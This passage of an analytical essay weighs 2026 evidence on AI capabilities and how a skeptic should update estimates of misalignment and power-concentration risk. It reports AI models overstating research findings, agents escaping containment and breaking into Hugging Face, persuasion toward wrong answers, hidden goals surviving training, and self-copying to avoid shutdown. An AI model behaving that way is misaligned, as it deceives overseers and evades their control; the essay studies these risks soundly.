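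So the mathematical results are weak evidence that AI will soon run law firms, but strong evidence against extending the same reply to creativity. In the keynote, Narayanan called creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task". He said language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great moments of insight that connect unrelated fields, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow areas. Three months later, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which addresses a central question about which calculations are hard even to approximate. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

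Nobody had to score that construction for creativity, because a computer could check the finished proof and the training apparently produced whatever inventiveness the proof required. If that generalizes, the limit falls on tasks whose final answers are hard to check, rather than on creative tasks as such.

That limit makes the reply more reassuring about political strategy than about the technical abilities that either a misaligned system or a plotter could use. Hacking is easy to check, because an attacker either gets in or doesn't, and parts of weapons design can be checked in simulation, but it is harder to check whether a plan would win over a parliament.

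### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is the most thoroughly tested. Metaculus regularly matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores since the series began. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

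| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, the professionals were well ahead of the bots and extending their lead. By the summer of 2026, the gap was so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The best professionals still do a little better individually than the best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

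Bots have also done well in more open competitions. Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning in the summer, and one won, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Luck matters a great deal over fifty questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) calls these "exhibition results" rather than strict head-to-head contests, a caution that carries some weight because de Neufville works with one of the companies that build the bots.

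ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, compares AI with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. Some of the benchmark's questions come automatically from data series such as stock prices, which suit a machine that can look up many base rates. Others come from prediction markets and more often require judgment about one-off events. On the market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute still concluded that its results fit equality better than an AI lead.

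Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes even that. The superforecasters' answers come from a single round in 2024, when they worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's own forecasters discuss questions in teams and keep revising. This difference is relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction refers particularly to teams, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* also objects that AI systems may simply copy the market. Forecasts from one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

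*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they had been given. After correcting for the number of tests, none beat the market, but Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. If failing to beat the market disqualifies the AI systems, it also disqualifies the superforecasters, so the copying objection is weaker evidence of human superiority than Good Judgment needs. The objection also doesn't explain the Metaculus results, because the bots there couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

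Good Judgment's most specific evidence comes from a Financial Times comparison of forecasts for American interest-rate decisions. The AI system only matched the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters were 100% confident of a cut, while the market put the probability in the low 90s, and the superforecasters were right. One correct forecast at 100% doesn't show whether they were skilled or overconfident, although Good Judgment says its forecasters consistently beat the market on these decisions.

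The prediction has survived so far, since matching humans isn't meaningfully outperforming them. Alexander (2026) goes a bit further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, though it remains unclear how well it handles conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. The trend from here matters more than a lead of a fraction of a point. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that chance sets a limit close to human performance, the bots should level off about where they are now. In July, Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, predicted a decisive answer within two years.

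Two things may spoil the test. First, top forecasters already use AI for research, as de Neufville notes, so the test may soon compare AI alone with AI plus a person. Narayanan would accept that contest because he sees AI as one of the tools that make people more capable. Second, a forecaster's speed and price matter as well as its accuracy. One AI forecast that Alexander bought took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8, while a human team would have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. A government that could ask ten thousand such questions would gain a lot even if no answer was better than a professional's.

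### Persuasion

The persuasion prediction is harder to score because researchers can't ethically run the experiment that would settle it. In the Knight essay, Narayanan and Kapoor criticize *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* on these grounds. In some of the study's tests, a chatbot only had to get people to say they believed something. In others, it had to get them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. Neither kind of test shows whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

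A 2025 experiment came closer. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct answers in an online quiz while either another person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding, but the model still succeeded more often, with both right and wrong answers. The people it steered toward wrong answers earned less.

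Those people did lose money because an AI persuaded them. But they were trying to win, the sums were small, and the AI was compared with untrained persuaders. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the model misled people about facts but didn't get anyone to knowingly act against their own interest. But very few fraud victims knowingly do that either. If the prediction covers only people who understand what they are giving up, it may well be true but offer little protection. If it includes deception, the quiz counts somewhat against it. The model in the quiz is also several generations old.

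### Easy questions, errands and a hardened network

The joint statement predicted that AI would combine very high benchmark scores with failures at simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) measured something close to this. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that some model had gotten wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%.

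The drop matters more than either figure because it reflects inconsistency. On roughly a tenth of the exam questions, the models were right on some attempts and wrong on others. If they had always failed on the same few questions, requiring consistency would hardly have changed their scores. In the Seoul keynote, Narayanan compared two agents that are both 70% accurate. One succeeds every time on the same 70% of tasks, so a company can use it for those. The other fails unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, which makes it close to useless for automation.

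Small failure rates add up over a long task. If booking a trip takes 20 steps and an agent gets each right 97% of the time, it finishes without a mistake only 54% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would do so 98% of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic because real agents can notice an error and try again. The exam also deliberately collected questions that trip models up. Still, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. That is a serious weakness for agents that have to use websites made for people. De Neufville said in August that forecasting agents can't always read pages that humans can.

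The expectation about booking flights looks sound, and the assistant described in Cotra's test has apparently not arrived in time. In July, Narayanan still had doubts about automating high-stakes work with general-purpose agents. His opinion matters more than usual here because the test was partly whether he would want to use the assistant himself.

The absence of a great assistant is weaker evidence than its arrival would have been. Cotra worried in the same interview that companies might use their AI for research instead of making a great assistant, since an assistant would be much easier to build once that research had succeeded. On that view, the lack of good assistants could mean that AI is progressing slowly, or that the fastest progress is happening where customers don't see it. Narayanan thought this unlikely, because he believes much of the learning has to come from real use.

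AI now performs one kind of long, difficult task very consistently, which is breaking into simulated computer networks. On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practicing attacks. This one imitated a company with hardened systems, and its designers had not planted any way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

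The conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Without defenders, the range couldn't show whether attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, which is another of Narayanan's tests. He told Cotra that he would take a danger threshold seriously if attackers in cybersecurity began to gain more. To measure this, he wanted someone to revive a contest like DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016 and set automated attackers against automated defenders.

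The gap between capability and reliability varies by task. The best models of late 2026 could take over a hardened network every time but still sometimes misread an easy picture.

### Whether AI is automating AI research

Narayanan names recursive self-improvement as something that could break the normal-technology framework, but people mean very different things by the term. At one extreme, he explained in Seoul, a model generates many small changes to its own design and a program keeps the ones that work. Researchers have done some form of this for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the ingenuity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas feed into new systems.

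Two experiments in 2026 tested something in between. Both had to account for the fact that models are trained on nearly everything published, so an agent that "discovers" a published method may just be recalling it. Narayanan's team therefore planned to give agents a few thousand dollars and a question that researchers had already answered but not yet published. Those researchers, who had spent months on the problem, could then judge the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports a test of this kind. The agents did all the engineering on two such questions, but the researchers who had already answered them rejected both results.

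In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups, which is a serious flaw in an automated researcher because its successors would build on the errors. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method, so their results are hard to interpret.

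Both experiments support the view that AI can do the checkable parts of research but not yet the parts that depend on judgment. But three research problems are a small sample, and the models were already aging. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed completely on the AISI network that OpenAI's next generation beat every time. Although its 15% result fairly reflects what AI could do in mid-2026, it is a poor basis for predicting what AI will be able to do in 2027.

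Google DeepMind supplied better evidence, from inside a laboratory, in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

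In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

The two statements are hard to reconcile if "recursive self-improvement" means an accelerating loop, but they are compatible if it means AI doing a large part of the work. Progress may be getting harder, so that the lab now needs all that AI labor to keep its index rising at the old rate. Other tasks may also limit the overall speed. If writing code is a third of the work and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only 1.5 times as fast. The situation could also have changed between October and late November. The October statement deserves more weight because it rests on measurements,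 while an executive explaining a company's success has reasons to describe its technology favorably.

Cotra asked Narayanan how he would react if logs from inside AI companies showed systems acting as team leaders, making purchasing decisions and moving significant amounts of money. He said that would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. The 88% figure suggests that Google DeepMind was not close to this in October. But the figure covers only one kind of work at one company, and nobody has published comparable numbers often enough to show a trend.

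### What the results do to each expectation

The mathematics and the AISI result refute one form of the capability ceiling, the idea that systems built on language models can only rearrange what people already know. An open problem has no published answer to memorize, and developers can't game a proof checker the way they can game a benchmark. A skeptic can still hold that AI will stay below experts wherever answers are hard to check. No result from 2026 rules that out, and the research experiments and the exam give it some support. But this claim is much narrower than "AI will disappoint", and it doesn't cover several of the abilities that help people or AI systems gain power.

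The evidence on whether to expect a long delay is mixed. AI reached one milestone more than two years earlier than even "AI 2027" predicted, which should make everyone less sure of their dates. But transformative capability also requires mundane tasks that AI still gets wrong, and how soon it improves at them depends heavily on whether automated research speeds up. The tie between people and AI at forecasting is also ambiguous, because it could mean that AI has reached a permanent limit or that it has paused briefly before surpassing people.

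These results leave the prediction of slow adoption almost unchanged, because hardly any of them measure use. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't lead a hospital to adopt an AI agent, and surveys of businesses still show gradual change. Narayanan and Kapoor gave uneven reliability as one reason to expect this. But gradual adoption doesn't favor their view over that of the "AI 2027" writers, who signed the same statement and also expected adoption to be gradual until strong AGI arrives. A measured acceleration in AI research would distinguish the two views, as would its continued absence after AI has taken over most of the research work.

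## How new capability evidence should change the order of priorities

In November 2026, after its staff had spent three months inside Anthropic, METR published an estimate of how much AI is speeding up the company's AI research. It concluded that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, mostly because of the company's own use of AI (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives reasons for caution. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic had commissioned the report, which appeared two weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public, and the most useful evidence was redacted because competitors might learn from it.

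How much a finding like this should change a skeptic's mind depends on how much more likely the finding would be if transformative AI were coming than if it weren't.

### One update, two different increases

The hypothetical skeptic from the earlier formula gives transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving, and each catastrophe a 10% chance if it does. If it doesn't, the residual risk is 0.01% for misalignment and 2% for extreme concentration. Suppose the skeptic now sees evidence that was ten times as likely to appear if transformative AI is coming (50%) as if it isn't (5%).

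A 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, multiplies those odds by ten. The new odds are 10 to 19, which makes P(T) 10/29, or about 34%. The two risks become:

Misalignment: 34.5% × 10% + 65.5% × 0.01% ≈ 3.5%

Concentration: 34.5% × 10% + 65.5% × 2% ≈ 4.8%

Before the new evidence, the risk was about 0.5% for misalignment and 2.4% for power concentration. The misalignment risk has since risen nearly sevenfold, while the concentration risk has only doubled. Almost all of the misalignment risk depended on P(T), so it grows almost in proportion to P(T). The concentration risk rose less because much of it did not depend on P(T).

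Power concentration is still the more likely catastrophe, but it is now only 1.4 times as likely as misalignment, down from nearly five times. A skeptic who divided their effort in proportion to the two risks should now divide it almost evenly. A skeptic who ignored misalignment because its probability was below 1% can no longer ignore it for that reason. The new evidence is no reason to stop working on concentration.

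The factor of ten is hard to estimate. "AI 2027" and Narayanan and Kapoor both allowed that AI might soon saturate the existing benchmarks, so saturation would have a factor close to one and barely favor either view. Results can also share a cause. If the skeptic counted two proofs by the same model as independent tenfold updates, P(T) would jump to 84%, although the second proof may add very little to the first.

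The 5% is no more certain. CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, and illustrates this with a die. Suppose one side certainly has a star and three others might. A person could reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident they are of rolling a star, but might answer 4/6 when asked whether a star could come up. A skeptic who prefers a range can still update it. If P(T) starts anywhere between 1% and 20%, the same evidence moves it to between 9% and 71%, and the probability of misalignment to between 0.9% and 7.1%. Both probabilities rise, but the size of the change depends mostly on where the skeptic started.

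### Evidence that separates the two risks

Other evidence concerns what would happen if transformative AI arrived. Suppose researchers find that their best methods fail to remove hidden goals from models, and the skeptic doubles P(risk | T) for misalignment to 20%. With P(T) at 5%, misalignment rises to 1%, still well below concentration at 2.4%. With P(T) at 34%, misalignment rises to 6.9%, above concentration at 4.8%. Misalignment becomes the larger risk once P(T) passes about 17%. Evidence that alignment is hard therefore matters much more to someone who has already accepted some evidence that capabilities are advancing.

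Evidence that AI systems obey their operators lowers the estimated risk of misalignment but may raise the estimated risk of power concentration, depending on who the operators are and whether anyone can check the instructions they give.

The signs of power concentration to watch are mostly outside the models, such as who owns the computers and how much outsiders can learn about AI progress. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an August interview that about a third of the computing power coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's report of faster progress matters for both risks, but Anthropic's redactions matter particularly for concentration. A company may have good commercial reasons to keep its methods secret, but then only a few people know how fast AI is improving and why, and everyone else has to rely on a summary.

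The table lists indicators and what each should move. The directions are judgments.

| Indicator | What it should move | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators measure a sustained speed-up in AI research at several companies | P(T) up, so both risks | AI may be improving its successors faster than people could |
| Agents run teams and spend large sums without approval | P(T) up; misalignment given T up | The agents are more capable, and people have given them power |
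| Agents become reliable at everyday errands | P(T) up, so both risks | Unreliability is a main reason to expect a delay |
| Progress stalls for years despite heavy investment | P(T) down, so both risks | Misalignment falls more in proportion because its residual is tiny |
| Models hide goals that training fails to remove | Misalignment given T up | A clean test record stops being reassuring |
| Alignment methods keep working on stronger models | Misalignment given T down; concentration given T perhaps up | Obedient systems also obey plotters |
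| The gap between private and public models widens | Concentration given T up | A few people have abilities that nobody else can match |
| Fewer companies lead, or a few own most of the computers | Concentration given T up | Fewer people need to agree, and fewer rivals can check them |
| Armies replace soldiers with AI | Concentration given T up; misalignment given T up | Soldiers can refuse orders, and weapons give a faulty system power |
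| Governments use existing AI to weaken courts and find protesters | Residual concentration up; concentration given T up | This needs no better AI and removes obstacles to later abuse |
| Businesses go on adopting AI slowly | P(T) hardly changes; misalignment given T down a little | People hand over less power, but laboratories are unaffected |

Capability results are better evidence about P(T) than about the terms that follow it. A person can be right about how capable AI will be and still have little idea who will end up controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the "AI 2027" writers, who published a forecast of 2026 in 2021. They call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but Kokotajlo has conceded that its predictions about the effects on society were mostly in the wrong direction.

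### How people have responded

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, revised his forecast more than most. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13 he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

His evidence included METR's report and the companies' own figures. Anthropic said that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Over the summer, the OpenAI researchers in the top tenth for AI use went from spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents to more than $7,000. The OpenAI figure measures spending, so it is weak evidence of what the company got in return.

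Patel's main reason was mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that AI can prove things but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and thinks AI research needs them even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so testing thousands of random conjectures would be of limited use to them, but an AI company wants a recipe that trains a better model, and testing thousands is a good way to find one.

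This argument depends on being able to tell quickly whether a recipe is better. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work lies in turning fuzzy goals into measures that a system can't game, and in gathering the data for them. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters a new video game. He and a Princeton student had also compared training sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs, but that most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers do without expertise in other subjects.

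That is a good answer for text prediction, but it is less convincing for the slow, messy jobs on which current agents fail, because nobody has an equally easy way to measure whether an agent would make a good hospital manager. Patel concedes that today's models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's work. His forecast requires fast progress on a narrow task to produce general ability within about a year.

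Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen much the same evidence and changed his views less. In a conversation published on November 27 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would explosively improve its own software over the next three years, using a roughly fixed stock of computers. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

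Erdil sounds like a skeptic by comparison, but his estimate is still too high to justify dismissing either risk. With the invented 10% risk given T, his 20% chance of transformative AI by 2029 contributes 2 percentage points to the probability of each catastrophe within three years, four times the skeptic's starting figure. The two men agreed that society needs a plan in either case.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have revised their forecasts both later and earlier. In a footnote to their joint statement in Asterisk, the three "AI 2027" writers said that their median dates were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published the scenario. By November 2025 they had pushed those dates back by two to four years. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that they now expect AI to beat top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028, and that they think a superhuman AI researcher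 will most likely arrive in 2027, mainly because of METR's finding. They deserve credit for also moving their dates back when progress was slow. But the latest revision puts a lot of weight on one company's results when outsiders can't see most of the evidence.

Narayanan has kept his framework. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity. He also argued that people wrongly treat general intelligence and superintelligence as near-automatic results of recursive self-improvement. He compared them to the islands of Hawaii, which explorers can call by one name from a distance but have to tell apart close to shore. When Anthropic published its automation figures in September, he similarly distinguished delegating a task to AI from automating the task, automating the whole process, and speeding up progress. The top level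 on Anthropic's scale of automation was still at 0%. He also said that individual researchers have become more productive for years while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and warned that AI could make this worse if everyone gets their ideas from similar models.

Each of these distinctions marks a place where the argument for rapid takeoff could fail. But "discontinuity" is a poor condition for abandoning the framework. "AI 2027" also predicts continuous progress, only very fast. If AI research doubled in speed every year, no single month would look like a break, and Narayanan could keep the framework throughout. He and Kapoor have also described their thesis as a "very weak claim" about how technology affects society, separate from any particular forecast. A claim that weak is hard to refute, so it gives people little guidance on when to change their priorities. The joint statement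 is more helpful because in it they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has found AI adoption and its economic effects unexpectedly slow, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Admits He Was 'Wrong' About AI* (August 2026). He could still expect very capable AI soon, and OpenAI benefits if people find its products less frightening. The programmer Fernando Borretti went from optimist to "doomer" as his P(T) rose, and ended up worried about both risks. In *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), he explains that he used to look forward to living on a universal basic income after AI took over the work. Then he asked why a state with AI to fight for it would keep paying people who could no longer strike.

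### Moving a test and finding that it was a bad one

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson thinks many people are refusing to update their views at all. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago, he and other skeptical computer scientists would have called it absurd to think a superintelligence would take over without warning. They would have expected signs first, such as AI agents escaping containment and conspiring to hack websites. Then AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium Prize Problems, and they would have said that was the time to panic.

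Both signs appeared in the summer of 2026. Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people insist that nobody doubted AI could do whatever it did last, then name a new feat that would change their minds. His own rule is "No backsies", and he says he was wrong about the greatest challenge of his lifetime and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for decades, was right.

The complaint is fair against anyone who ignores a result they once said would matter, but people also discover that a test measured the wrong thing. A machine that can solve the Navier–Stokes problem can't necessarily do easier things, such as book a flight, though in 2006 it was natural to assume it could. Aaronson himself says that the change is "wildly unevenly distributed" and that he still unloads the dishwasher. So the result confirmed that warning signs would come first, which is what his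 old test was about, but it was weaker evidence of general ability than people would have guessed in 2006.

An objection to a benchmark is easier to trust if it was made before AI scored well. Narayanan and Kapoor said in the 2025 statement that benchmarks have poor "construct validity", meaning that a high score doesn't show the ability being tested. They said this while saturation was still a forecast, so they can discount saturated benchmarks now without changing their standard. Good Judgment objected only after AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but it was right that the human baseline was outdated. Critics who object late can show that they aren't making excuses by naming a better test and accepting the result. Live contests against current professionals are such a test, and the humans' lead in them has almost disappeared.

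A skeptic who objects that solving open problems is weak evidence of general ability should also treat earlier failures to solve them as weak evidence against it. If that skeptic once cited AI's weakness at mathematics as a reason for a low P(T), that reason is gone, and they should raise P(T) a bit even without counting the success as evidence.

A result from a flawed test can still be evidence. If the skeptic decides that an achievement was three times as likely in a world where transformative AI is coming as in one where it isn't, instead of ten times, P(T) still rises from 5% to about 14%, and the misalignment risk rises to 1.4%. P(T) would stay at 5% only if the skeptic believed the achievement was equally likely in both worlds.

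The pseudonymous blogger theahura goes further in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), arguing that skeptics should now have to explain why AI can't do a given job, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing it and train AI on the recordings. This argument is reasonable for desk work, but it gives no timeline. A skeptic who expects a long delay can accept that AI will eventually do every job and still disagree about the next twenty years.

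### How far forecasters expected evidence to move them

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find evidence that both sides would accept in advance. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, argued and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The institute's researchers published the results in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" and in a journal in 2025 as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

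In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the skeptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Lack of effort doesn't explain the remaining gap, since the median skeptic put in 80 hours and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. One of the questions most likely to reduce the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

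That figure averages over the possible answers, so it can hide a rare result that would change minds a great deal. The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about alignment research, while the skeptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI actually seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group thought near-term economic effects or progress in most capabilities would be very informative.

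The reason is that the skeptics already expected powerful AI. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. If we treat the medians as one person's views and assume no risk without such AI, the skeptics' 0.12% implies a risk of about 0.13% given powerful AI, so proof that it would arrive would hardly have changed their estimate. They thought P(risk | T) was low, partly because they expected society to respond and thought killing everyone would remain difficult. They also didn't expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group.

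The study therefore doesn't help much in judging how far capability evidence should move someone whose doubts are about P(T), but it is more useful for deciding what a skeptic about consequences should watch. The July break-in at Hugging Face resembles the kind of real demonstration the skeptics asked for, although the agents didn't have to copy themselves or resist a shutdown to carry it out.

Several later projects track beliefs over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collects monthly forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is about 4% a year if spread evenly, and the event happened within the first year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how, in June 2026, the panel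 repeated one of its earliest questions, on AI's effect on society by 2040, for the first time. A pilot by METR (2025) and the institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would predict given various hypothetical results, which lets people commit to an update beforehand.

Track records don't clearly favor either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared more recent forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also underestimated it. The superforecasters'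 recent underestimates are a reason to raise a P(T) borrowed from them, but don't show that they are wrong about what would follow from T.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel's experts now estimate a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050. The institute has also started asking AI models for weekly estimates, including how the risks would change if capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected. Those conditional forecasts are close to the terms in the formula, though a cautious reader might still hesitate to rely on AI models to estimate the danger from AI.

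### The cost of waiting

Anyone who waits for clearer evidence assumes there will be time to act on it. Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, doubts this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano would pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

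Acting too early does harm. A pause delays useful medicines and software, and rules written for the wrong kind of system can stay in force for decades. Politicians who accept a burdensome emergency measure and then see no emergency may refuse the next request, even if the danger is real that time.

How these costs compare depends on a safeguard's price and how long it takes to build. Suppose a misalignment catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a safeguard would halve its probability. At the skeptic's original 0.5%, the safeguard saves about 2.5 units on average, so the skeptic should buy it now if it costs 1 unit but wait for more evidence if it costs 10. After the tenfold evidence raises the risk to 3.5%, the safeguard would save about 17 units on average and be worth buying even at 10.

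But suppose the safeguard takes so long to build that, if work begins only after the evidence appears, it is ready in time in one case out of five. Then it saves about 3.5 units and isn't worth 10, so a skeptic who waited for good evidence would get it too late to justify building the safeguard.

An agency can avoid this problem by funding preparation early. It can train inspectors, draft a law and test a shutdown procedure long before it uses them. With the earlier numbers, the skeptic has about a 7% chance of seeing the tenfold evidence. If preparation guaranteed that the safeguard would be ready in time, it would be worth roughly half a unit, or 5% of the full price. Low expectations can justify only about that much spending on expensive measures aimed solely at misalignment.

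Waiting for more evidence is riskier with concentration of power than with misalignment. A misaligned agent that breaks into a company does not control the police, and when this happened in 2026, the victims and the press soon found out. People who are gathering power can hide the evidence, and by the time it is clear, they may run the agencies that would have to respond.

People also have to arrange in advance to get evidence of new capabilities. OpenAI wrote in September, in a post that Narayanan quotes, that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. Outsiders can hold the company to that position only if they can tell when such self-improvement starts. Narayanan and Kapoor and the "AI 2027" writers agreed in their joint statement that information about capability trends and safety incidents should reach the public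 quickly, and that this would be useful even if recursive self-improvement never happens. Skeptics who intend to wait for evidence have especially good reason to want evaluators inside the companies now, with the right to publish what they find.
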